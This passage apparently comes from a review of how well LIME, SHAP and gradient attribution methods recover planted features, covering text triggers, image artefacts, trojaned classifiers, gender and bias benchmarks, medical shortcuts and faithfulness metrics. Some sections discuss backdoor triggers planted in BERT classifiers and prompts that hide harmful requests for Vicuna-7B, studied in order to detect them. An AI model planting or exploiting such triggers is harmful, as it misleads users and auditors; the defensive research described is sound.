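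LIME's precision also depends on what replaces a removed word. On the short film-review sentences, precision for a word in context was 0.88 with the unknown-word marker, 0.62 with BERT's mask marker and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues think this is because BERT's training on the classification task includes the unknown-word marker but not the mask marker. If so, the classifier's output on a masked text would partly reflect the unfamiliar marker.

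Deleting words, which is standard in LIME's own text software, was worse on average than replacing them with a marker. Deletion did better in some cases, such as the LSTM on the Wikipedia comments, where it raised precision for a word in context from 0.85 to 0.96. No setting was best in every case, and someone searching for an unknown shortcut has no planted words to compare the settings on.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that masking single words often destroys the meaning that a classifier responds to, especially in toxicity detection, so it uses a language model to write fluent altered copies instead. Free paraphrasing would change syntax, word choice and tone all at once, so *LIME-LLM* restricts what each copy may change. Fluency seems to matter less for planted nonsense words, which were never part of the sentence's meaning, than for real biases carried by ordinary language.

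### A ranking that reverses

Bastings and colleagues also tested methods that use the network's internal workings. These methods rely on the *gradient*, which measures how quickly the output changes as the numbers representing a word change. Each word is represented by hundreds of numbers, so its gradient has hundreds of components, which each method reduces to one score. *Gradient length* is the square root of the sum of the squared components. *Gradient times input* multiplies each component by the corresponding number for the word and adds up the results. *Integrated gradients* is similar, but averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

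The next table compares these methods with LIME, run with 3,000 copies and the unknown-word marker. The integrated gradients results are for the version that explains the raw class score, averages over 1,000 steps and uses a text of unknown-word markers (LSTM) or mask markers (BERT) as its neutral input.

| Classifier | Method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
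| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.71–0.81 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |

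Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but poor on the LSTM, where it typically found about half of a two-word rule. Gradient times input found every planted word on the LSTM but missed most of them on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because the network has shortcuts between its layers, but they did not test this.

Small choices could matter as much as the choice of method. Replacing the length of the gradient with the average of its components cut precision on BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative components cancel out. Some researchers had rejected gradient length because it has no sign and so doesn't show whether a word counts for or against a class, but the sign hardly matters for finding a planted word.

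LIME's results were less extreme. It was never the worst method in any column, and it always found the single word, which is an advantage when nobody knows in advance which method suits the classifier. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP, so there is no direct evidence about it from their experiment.

All these figures come from a single run with one trained network per combination, so a difference such as 0.77 against 0.78 is not meaningful. The reversal between the LSTM and BERT is far too large and too consistent across datasets to dismiss for that reason, although another training run might change its size.

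### Recovering repeated trigger words

More recent evidence on Shapley values comes from security research, where a *trigger* is a planted word that makes a classifier give a chosen answer. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, inserted the meaningless trigger "cf" three times into each text and checked how many of the copies an explanation listed. On IMDB reviews, the top five words of a Shapley explanation included 49.1% of the copies on average, compared with 89.2% for their own method, EnsembleSHAP.

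The comparison is less damaging to Shapley values than it appears, because the two methods did not explain the same classifier. Wang and Jia's classifier is an ensemble. It takes 1,000 random fragments of a text, each containing a fifth of the words, asks a BERT model to classify every fragment, and goes with the majority. Explaining this ensemble with 1,000 altered copies would take a million queries to BERT. Wang and Jia therefore applied LIME and Shapley values to the single BERT model, while EnsembleSHAP explained the ensemble by reusing its votes:

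$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,P(\text{fragment votes for the winning class} \mid \text{fragment contains word } i),$$

where $d$ is the number of words in the text. Wang and Jia prove that this score ranks words in the same order as the ensemble's exact Shapley values. Its high recall is thus evidence that a Shapley ranking can reveal the trigger when the estimate is good enough.

The results for longer lists fit this reading. The table shows the average share of the three copies that appeared in each method's top ten words. AG News is a set of short news items.

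| Method | SST2 sentences | IMDB reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.498 | 0.088 | 0.276 |
| Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.608 | 0.936 |
| EnsembleSHAP | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.983 |

Shapley values did badly only on the long reviews. Wang and Jia estimated them from random orders of the words, with a budget of 1,000 queries per text. An order takes about one query per word, so the budget covers more than 40 orders for an SST2 sentence but only about five for a review of 200 words. If one "cf" is enough to set the prediction, the credit in each order goes to whichever copy arrives first. The chance that a particular copy never comes first in five orders is

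$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.13,$$

and in such a small sample ordinary words can also pick up large scores by luck. With 40 orders, the chance is negligible.

LIME's figures are much lower here than its near-perfect results on single words in Bastings and colleagues' tests. A random list of ten words from an SST2 sentence would contain over 40% of the copies, so 0.498 is barely better than guessing. The repetition probably explains much of this. Wang and Jia counted each "cf" as a separate feature, and removing one copy changes nothing while the other two remain. When half of a text's words are removed at random, all three copies disappear only about one time in eight, and LIME gives less weight to texts with more words removed. LIME's usual text version removes every occurrence of a word together, so it would treat the three copies as a single feature that is easy to detect.

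Wang and Jia also used the language model Vicuna-7B to recognise prompts that hid a harmful request inside other text. LIME did better than Shapley values on one type of prompt, where its top ten words included 28.9% of the words in the request and theirs included 11.9%. On the other two types, the methods differed by no more than about two percentage points. The request is a less certain ground truth than "cf", because the model may have reacted to the suspicious text around it.

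The evidence on language models with a planted word is still thin because the scores for "Bumfuzzle" in the XAI-Units test differed so much between the two versions of the model.

### Inserted words and missing words

Attribution methods may be better at finding features that are present, such as a planted word, than at finding ones that are missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) examined this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. For a task that involved classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, they used SHAP to score features that a separate tool had extracted from one of the model's layers. They then compared pairs of sentences that differed only in a known piece of sentiment.

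The attributions identified the relevant signal with a score of 0.792 when the difference was an insertion and 0.520 when it was a deletion, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attributions detect the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence. Their features are not words, so the figures do not transfer directly to an ordinary LIME or SHAP explanation. But LIME and SHAP are even more clearly limited on text, since they score only the words that are present and so cannot show when a classifier treats a word's absence as evidence.

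### Gender words as ground truth

Made-up words are unlike the features that cause concern in practice. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used gender words instead. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". BERT's task was to classify each sentence by gender. Apart from small changes of grammar, the versions differ only in their gender words, so only those words can be used to tell them apart.

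A harder variant changed only the words for the sentence's subject, so a sentence with a male subject could still mention his aunt. The classifier then has to distinguish the subject's gender from that of other people in the sentence, and the benchmark counts a high importance score for "aunt" as an error.

Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of BERT on this task while keeping accuracy similar. The explanations matched the gender words better when more layers were trained, particularly when these included the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors partly reflect gender bias that BERT acquired from its original training text.

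That suggestion shows why the benchmark can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. If an explanation highlights "heart", this may be a false alarm, or BERT may associate "heart" with women, so that the word shifts its output without improving its accuracy. Wilming and colleagues explicitly define a correct explanation by which words are statistically related to the label rather than which words the model uses. A planted-feature test would need a further check, such as replacing "heart" and measuring the change in the output.

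### Biases that nobody planted

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, made a check of this kind on hate-speech classifiers. They did not plant a bias. They took comments that mention a race, gender or religion, swapped the identity words for those of another group, and measured how far the predicted probability moved. For a comment $x$ about group $g$, with $G$ the set of groups, the *individual unfairness* is

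$$IU(x) = \left|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \right|,$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original comment and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten for group $g'$. They then tested whether the identity words had larger attributions in the comments where this number was larger.

The better methods gave identity words larger scores when predictions depended more on those words. Wang and colleagues took 4,000 predictions that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, made about race-related comments, and split them in half by the identity words' scores, measured as gradient length. Swapping the identity words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with larger scores and 0.09 points in the other half. For comparison, they asked Qwen3-4B which predictions relied on bias. It flagged only 86,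 and those had less individual unfairness than the rest.

Some of that gap may come from the model's confidence rather than bias. When a model is almost certain of its prediction, changing any word tends to have little effect, so both the gradient and the unfairness are small. Wang and colleagues tried rescaling the attributions but got their best results with the raw scores, as would be expected if overall sensitivity explained part of the gap.

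The most successful methods were gradient length, related methods, and *occlusion*, which removes one word at a time and records the change. Occlusion has an advantage here because removing an identity word is very close to swapping it. Wang and colleagues also tested Kernel SHAP but do not name it among the best methods, and they did not test LIME. They found that a method's faithfulness on other measures did not determine how well it detected bias.

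Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers, which is the task closest to the one in the original LIME paper. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each larger language model, most of them modified to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average attribution on identity words in a validation set, and compared this ranking with individual unfairness on the test set. No attribution method consistently did as well as simply swapping the identity words in the validation set and measuring unfairness directly. For the larger language models, this put all four versions in the right order, and it often took less computation than the explanations. Wang and colleagues think the modifications change how attributions behave, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare.

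## Tests on image classifiers trained on altered data

A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and a feature planted in it can be anything from a small mark to a slight blur over most of the picture. Zhou and colleagues covered much of this range with photographs of birds. They trained a network to identify species, picked out four pairs that it often confused, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each test they took one pair, replaced the labels with coin flips, and added an artefact to every image whose new label was positive. They used five artefacts:

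- a blur outside a circle in the middle of the picture
- a dimming that is strongest at the centre
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours
- a vertical stripe in which random colours replace some of the pixels
- a watermark, "IMG" followed by four random digits, somewhere inside a fixed rectangle.

The test used 100 classifiers, each trained from scratch on a random pair of species with a random artefact. All were ResNet-34s, a standard image network with 34 layers. Seventy scored above 95% on test images. With coin-flip labels, nearly all the attribution for these 70 should fall in the joint effective region, the area the artefact could have changed.

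Zhou and colleagues tested LIME, three methods based on the network's gradients or internal responses, and GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP that averages gradients between the image and a set of background images. None of the five consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image. A random explanation would have put 40% there. The average pixel inside the region therefore got

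$$\frac{0.69/0.40}{0.31/0.60} \approx 3.3$$

times as much attribution as the average pixel outside it. That is enough to make the region stand out for someone who knows where to look, but nearly a third of the attribution fell on parts of the picture that were no help in predicting the label.

Some of that third may be correct. High accuracy shows that the rest of the photograph rarely changes the classifier's answer, but a bird's plumage could still move the score slightly, and SHAP would be right to report this. The measure also adds up absolute values, so small random errors on some 30,000 pixels outside the region accumulate instead of cancelling out. But an auditor looking at the explanation can't tell these harmless causes from real reliance on the bird. SHAP's success also depended strongly on the type of artefact, so Zhou and colleagues would not trust it on a model whose artefacts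 are unknown.

### Absent, faint and partly useful artefacts

The explanations often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think the classifier predicts "negative" by default when it finds no watermark, so the explanation should highlight the place where one would have been.

LIME has particular difficulty when the classifier's answer depends on a missing watermark, because it can blank out a watermark but can't add one. If none of the altered copies of a photograph contains a watermark, the classifier's answer stays "negative" and LIME has no basis for attributing it to the empty place. SHAP is better equipped because the researchers used the whole test set as its background. About half of those images had the artefact, so SHAP could compare an unmarked photograph with marked ones. If a classifier detects cancer from a timestamp, the explanation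 for any healthy patient might highlight tissue when the real reason for the answer was the missing timestamp.

Zhou and colleagues used another 100 classifiers to test how visible an artefact must be for the methods to reveal it. They kept the artefact's region fixed and varied its strength over five levels, for example from 7 to 15 pixels for the watermark's font size, or from 2% to 10% of pixels replaced in the noisy stripe. SHAP gave more attribution to more visible watermarks, but no other combination of method and artefact showed a consistent trend. The researchers point out that people rely on explanations most for faint artefacts, which no method found reliably.

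They also applied the explanation methods to the classifiers at intermediate stages of training. Because only the artefact predicts the labels, a classifier whose accuracy is rising must be relying more on the artefact. The artefact's share of attribution should therefore rise too, even if a method always assigns some attribution elsewhere, so this test is more forgiving than requiring 100% of attribution to fall on the artefact. The rise was clearest for SHAP on watermarks, and slight or noisy for the other methods and artefacts.

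In the last experiment, the researchers trained 120 classifiers with $r$, the probability of keeping the original label, between 0.5 and 1. They checked whether the artefact received at least its predicted minimum share of the attribution, $1.5 - r$. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only on photographs that contained the watermark. For the other artefacts, even SHAP showed no such trend, and it made little difference whether the two species looked alike.

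Several methods, including one designed to estimate Shapley values, disagree with a bound that Zhou and colleagues derive from Shapley's rule. They find this worrying, but the bound divides the classifier's accuracy on many images among the features, while SHAP divides a single prediction, so the two need not agree. The results at $r = 0.5$ are stronger evidence, because the bird is then useless for predicting the label, however one divides the credit.

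### How LIME's segments can hide an artefact

LIME scores patches of an image rather than individual pixels, so its explanation depends on the patch boundaries. Zhou and colleagues used quickshift, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour, and expected it to miss faint artefacts. A mark that blends into its surroundings is grouped into the same patch. If 200 pixels of lettering lie in a patch of 1,000, every pixel in the patch gets the same score, so the lettering gets only 20% of the patch's attribution even when LIME has found the right patch.

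An artefact that crosses several patches causes a different problem. Suppose that a noisy stripe runs through $k$ patches, and that the classifier recognises the stripe from any one of them. LIME blanks each patch with probability one half. Blanking a particular patch changes the answer only if the other $k-1$ are blank as well, so if all the copies have equal weight, each patch gets a coefficient of

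$$\beta = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}.$$

LIME's coefficient for each patch is 1 with one patch, about 0.06 with five, and about 0.002 with ten, which would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Exact Shapley values would give each of the ten patches a tenth of the credit. LIME had the same problem with text when Wang and Jia repeated a trigger word three times.

Blanking a patch may also fail to remove the artefact. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which replace a blanked patch with its own average colour. A dimmed patch stays dim, and a blurred patch loses its remaining detail, so a classifier that relies on blur might respond to it more strongly than before. For these artefacts, LIME may never test the classifier on a copy without the feature it relies on, however well the patches fit.

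In 2022, while testing another kind of explanation, Adebayo and colleagues ran several segmentation algorithms on images with a planted hospital tag, striped pattern or blurred background. The algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

*AttributionLab* shows how much the choice of algorithm matters when everything else stays the same. Zhang and colleagues applied LIME to their hand-written network, which counts coloured pixels, and compared the result with the pixels they knew to be relevant. They used the F1 score, which is high only if most of the attribution falls on relevant pixels and covers most of them. A method fails if its score is below 0.5.

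| Segmentation algorithm | LIME's F1 score |
|---|---|
| Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects | At least 0.6 |
| Quickshift | Between 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Felzenszwalb, which merges similar neighbouring regions | Below 0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better segmentation is a promising way to improve LIME. That seems right for objects with clear outlines, like the patches of solid colour in their images. Better segmentation would probably help much less with a faint blur or scattered noise, which have no outline.

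They also tested DeepSHAP, another version of SHAP for neural networks. Ignoring the signs of the attributions, they found that it located the relevant pixels well enough to pass. When they scored positive and negative attributions separately, it failed on both, often giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. DeepSHAP could therefore show that a watermark matters without showing which class it favours.

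Integrated gradients also failed when the reference image was black, but passed when it was very dark grey, the images' actual background colour. An unsuitable background could distort SHAP's results in a similar way.

### Finding the trigger of a trojan

Security researchers also plant triggers in image classifiers, where the trigger may be a small square instead of a word. They call the planted rule a *trojan*. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted trojans in 36 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Half of the classifiers responded to a single grey square. The others each had eight triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. The researchers then used seven methods, including LIME but not SHAP, to explain the wrong answers.

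Lin and colleagues drew a box around the area each explanation highlighted and measured its *overlap* with the trigger, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They also restored the original pixels inside the box and recorded how often the classifier returned to the correct answer, which they call the *recovering rate*. LIME had or tied for the best recovering rate on 8 of the 18 classifiers with one trigger and on 14 of the 18 with eight triggers.

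LIME did less well on overlap. Its average overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, and was sometimes very low even when the recovering rate was high. For one network with triggers of different shapes, LIME recovered the correct answer every time with an overlap of 0.18. If the box contained the whole trigger, it was more than five times the trigger's size. The recovering rate doesn't penalise oversized boxes, since a box around the entire picture would restore the original image. Lin and colleagues say LIME can reveal the entire trigger, which may be true, but a person would often have to work out which part of the highlighted area was the trigger.

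LIME did worse on large triggers, with a recovering rate of 0.60 to 0.81 for squares 60 pixels wide, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for squares 20 pixels wide. A larger square is more likely to fall across several patches. Lin and colleagues also note that any part of a trigger left outside the box can be enough to keep the image misclassified.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a less favourable result from comparing 16 attribution methods with an edge detector. An edge detector marks the outlines in a picture without using the classifier, so an explanation that does no better gives the user no information about the model. The triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley face or a green star, that the researchers placed at random and that covered about 8% of the image. The classifier mislabelled images containing them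 at least 92% of the time.

Casper and colleagues used two networks and 100 images to calculate the correlation between each explanation and the trigger's true location. Only occlusion, which covered one part of the image at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. LIME and Shapley value sampling did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but Kernel SHAP and GradientSHAP did not.

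SHAP's failure may come partly from its settings. Casper and colleagues used the methods off the shelf from the Captum library. If Kernel SHAP treats each pixel of a 224 by 224 image as a separate feature, it has to estimate 50,176 scores, far too many to estimate well from an ordinary sample. Occlusion suits a compact trigger about the size of its window, but in Lin and colleagues' tests its recovering rate fell to 0.09 in one of the networks when the trigger was a large square at random positions.

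Both trojan benchmarks apply the explanation methods to images that contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues stress that an auditor without such an image can't learn about the trigger from attribution methods, since these only score features of the image they are given.

### Comparing an explanation with an ideal one

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues reported one of the more encouraging results for LIME and SHAP on images. They took a classifier of birds in the sky and dogs in bamboo and compared the explanations from 15 methods with an ideal map that attributed the classification entirely to the background. They measured the match by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59 and Kernel SHAP 0.58, while the best method, integrated gradients, scored 0.70.

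Adebayo and colleagues also used a more lenient ideal, which weights the background according to the explanation of the same background without an animal. Against it, LIME scored 0.88 and Kernel SHAP 0.78, the lowest of the 15 scores. They take the high scores as evidence that the methods identify the background. But this comparison mainly checks whether the explanation of the background stays the same when an animal appears in front of it, so a method that always highlighted the same irrelevant piece of sky would score well.

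The choice of ideal can reverse a method's result. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, had the highest score on the lenient version (0.98) and one of the two lowest on the strict version (0.075). The strict version also has a weakness, since Zhou and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on these pictures might use the animal as well.

### When nobody knows what to look for

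Adebayo and colleagues returned to the question in 2022 with a harder version, in which the auditor doesn't know what the artefact is. They used hand X-rays classified by stage of bone development, knee X-rays classified by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They tested four gradient-based methods but not LIME or SHAP, so the results are only indirect evidence about those two.

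For each artefact they compared spurious models, which rely on it, with normal models, which don't. They used structural similarity again, in four comparisons:

- *Known artefact*: a spurious model's explanation of an image with the artefact, against an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high score is good.
- *Unknown artefact*: the two models' explanations of an image without the artefact. A high score is bad, because nothing in the explanation would warn the auditor.
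- *False alarm*: the two models' explanations of an image with the artefact. A high score is bad, because the normal model appears to rely on the artefact too.
- *False alarm against the ideal*: the normal model's explanation of an image with the artefact, against the ideal map for the spurious model. A high score is again bad.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four methods.

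| Images and artefact | Known artefact | Unknown artefact | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knees, tag | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs, tag | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Hands, blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 | – |
| Knees, blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 | – |
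| Dogs, blur | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 | – |

The methods highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, and did about as well with stripes. They largely missed the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was in the image.

The scores for known tags look much weaker next to the false-alarm scores. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's explanation matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on the tag (0.71), so an auditor could not have told from a highlighted tag which model was being explained. Integrated gradients separated the two cases best on the hand X-rays, at 0.67 against 0.46. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back through the network, had the highest scores for known tags but also the highest false-alarm scores.

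The figures for unknown artefacts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the spurious model's explanations and the normal model's was only 0.32 to 0.42, and by the researchers' own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. Taken literally, this means the explanations differed. However, two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and an auditor can use the difference only if they have a normal model for comparison.

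### A classifier in place of the auditor

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) take up this difficulty in a direct reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, where they argue that similarity scores mean little without a baseline. In one of their examples, a perfect explanation scored 1.000 on the known-artefact measure and random noise scored 0.965. Noise scored far lower in the 2020 experiment, so the effect evidently depends on the images and the noise, but the example shows that a high similarity score can be meaningless on its own.

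Cardozo and colleagues replaced the measure with the accuracy of a classifier that predicts, from one explanation, whether a spurious or a normal model produced it. For each artefact, they trained 100 models of each kind to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is called the *explainer divergence score*, and 50% is chance.

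These tests used integrated gradients, not LIME or SHAP, on two sets of computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (objects in a room). The "unrelated" columns cover images that don't contain the artefact and belong to a class it was never associated with.

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
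| Small square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 99% | 98% |

The explanations clearly contain information about whether a model is spurious, which contradicts the strongest reading of the 2022 results. But the classifier's success on unrelated images is doubtful evidence that the explanations are faithful. Nothing in those images should make the two kinds of model behave differently, and when Cardozo and colleagues simulated perfect explanations, the guesses on such images were no better than chance. The classifier must have picked up some other trace of how the models were trained. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see this information.

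The artefact was also not entirely unknown, because the classifier had already been trained on 70 models with the same artefact on the same task. An auditor who could train those models would not need to discover the artefact. The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues test whether an explanation would alert someone who doesn't know what to look for, while Cardozo and colleagues test whether a classifier trained on relevant examples could detect a problem from the explanation.

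### Shortcuts in newer medical models

Recent work on medical images has examined shortcuts that nobody planted, often using explanation methods other than SHAP and LIME. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that takes both images and text and was used to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. These devices show that a doctor already suspected an illness, even if the X-ray contains no signs of one.

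LIME or SHAP could in principle highlight a wire because it has a definite location in the image, but some shortcuts have no definite location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that models can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image even when experts see no sign of it. If a diagnostic model used that signal, a perfectly faithful map might cover most of the X-ray without showing a doctor what the model had detected.

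Looking inside the network may work better for such cases. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that noise spread evenly across an image shows up in a network's earlier layers, while a red square shows up in the later ones.

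## How the results compare with other measures of faithfulness

Researchers usually score an explanation of an ordinary model by altering the features the explanation ranks highest and seeing how the model's output changes, as Balfaqih and Arief did with their freight models. Planted rules also help test such a measure, because they show when it gives a correct explanation a bad score.

### Deleting features, keeping them, or retraining without them

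Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define two common measures for a set $R$ of top-ranked features. Let $f$ be the probability of the predicted class, $x^{\setminus R}$ the input without those features, and $x^{R}$ the input with only those features. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R}).$$

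Treating high comprehensiveness as good assumes that the prediction needs the top features even when all the others are present. Treating low sufficiency as good assumes that the top features can produce the prediction alone. A third measure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top features throughout the dataset, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. It assumes that no other feature carries the same information.

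The table shows how these measures score explanations of four invented rules when one column is deleted or kept at a time. The columns are balanced and unrelated, except in the last row, where postcode always matches race. The defendant has a 1 in every column, and deleting a column changes its value to 0. Each cell gives the score for an explanation that ranks a column the rule uses highest, then the score for one that ranks an unused column highest.

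| Model predicts reoffending if the person has a 1 for | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy lost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Race or prior conviction | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.25, 0 |
| Race and prior conviction | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0 |
| Race, with postcode as an unused copy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

All three measures work when the model uses race alone, and each fails on one of the other rules. If either race or a prior conviction is enough, deleting race changes nothing, so the correct explanation has the same comprehensiveness as a useless one. If the model needs both race and a prior conviction, keeping only race gives a prediction of 0. If postcode duplicates race, a model retrained without one column uses the other.

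Sufficiency can also be misleading when a classifier gives a default answer. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) points out that many classifiers have one class for everything that doesn't fit elsewhere, and that altered inputs tend to land in it. If a classifier labels a picture "negative" whenever it finds no watermark, it will probably give an almost entirely blank picture the same label. Almost any explanation of a negative label would then have good sufficiency.

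For numeric columns, researchers often add random noise instead of deleting a value. The *prediction gap on important features* (PGI) is the average change in the model's output when they add noise to the features an explanation ranks highest. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model outputs 1 whenever the first column is above zero, and the input's value in that column is 2. Narrow noise never pushes the value below zero, so the only column the model uses gets a PGI of 0. Wider noise can push it below zero, but also produces values that are unlikely in real data.

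### Predicting the size of the change

*Infidelity* uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. For a random change $I$ to the input, it compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the one that occurs:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

A perfect score is 0. The measure assumes that the effects of separate features add up, at least for the changes the experimenter chooses to test, and that choice can decide the result. One example is the earlier rule "race or prior conviction", applied to a defendant with both. Exact Shapley values give each column ½ when the baseline is someone with neither. If every test change switches off only one column, the output never changes, so the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.25 and an explanation that gives both columns zero scores 0. If a third, equally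 likely change switches off both columns together, the Shapley values score better, at 0.17 against 0.33 for the all-zero explanation.

SHAP can also get a worse infidelity score than LIME on the simplest planted rule. When race alone determines the output, LIME gives race an attribution of 1 and SHAP gives it 0.486. Both attributions are correct, but for different comparisons. Switching race off lowers the output by 1, so the squared error for that change is 0 for LIME and 0.26 for SHAP.

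Rawal and colleagues argue that measures of this kind are inherently biased towards particular methods. A measure that alters inputs in the same way as LIME or Kernel SHAP will favour that method, whatever the model does. Sarpong and Commey list an even more one-sided measure, which checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and its reference value. SHAP passes this check by construction, and would still pass if someone swapped the race and postcode scores with each other.

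### Why ROAR contradicts theory

When Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR in 2019, many popular explanation methods appeared to do no better than deleting features at random. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to information that remains after the deletion. Some of it comes from duplicate features, and some from features that the original model never learned to use. The paper focuses mainly on a third source, features with negative attributions, which ROAR leaves in place because it deletes the highest-scoring features first.

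The race-only model shows how serious this can be. Suppose SHAP explains the probability of reoffending for everyone. Race gets an attribution of +0.486 for people coded 1 and −0.514 for people coded 0. ROAR therefore replaces race with its average, 0.514, in the first group and leaves it unchanged in the second. The race column now contains 0.514 for everyone the model predicts will reoffend and 0 for everyone else. A retrained model can still be right every time, so ROAR would rate a perfect explanation as worthless.

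Explaining each person's predicted class would solve the problem here, but it would not always work with more classes. Cai and colleagues show that a feature can raise a class's raw score and still lower its probability, because it raises other classes' scores more. For example, if "dog" and "wolf" start with equal scores, a feature that adds 1 to the score for dog and 2 to the score for wolf cuts the probability of dog from 50% to 27%. ROAR would keep this feature when deleting the evidence for "dog", and the retrained model could use it to recognise dogs.

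Their remedy is to keep the top features, delete the rest and retrain, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation method. They compared this procedure with ROAR on three small image datasets, with 90% of the features deleted. All three gradient-based methods scored worse than random under ROAR, while integrated gradients consistently ranked first under the new procedure. A version that retrains only the network's final layer, on a tenth of the data, is about 100 times faster.

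Cai and colleagues count the new ranking as a success because theory favours integrated gradients. That is a weak test, because an evaluation should also check the theory. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 on their measure for a convolutional network but only 3.3, close to random, for a transformer. Expected gradients, the method behind GradientSHAP, scored 20.7 and 15.6 respectively. Cai and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients failed on the transformer, but nobody knows which features the transformer relied on, so the measure could equally be wrong.

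Keeping only the features an explanation identifies and retraining the model can also miss a wrong explanation. If postcode duplicates race, an explanation that wrongly identifies postcode preserves full accuracy, because the retrained model can use postcode in place of race. Retraining only the final layer should help, because the earlier layers of a model that ignores postcode would still ignore it.

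### When measures disagree

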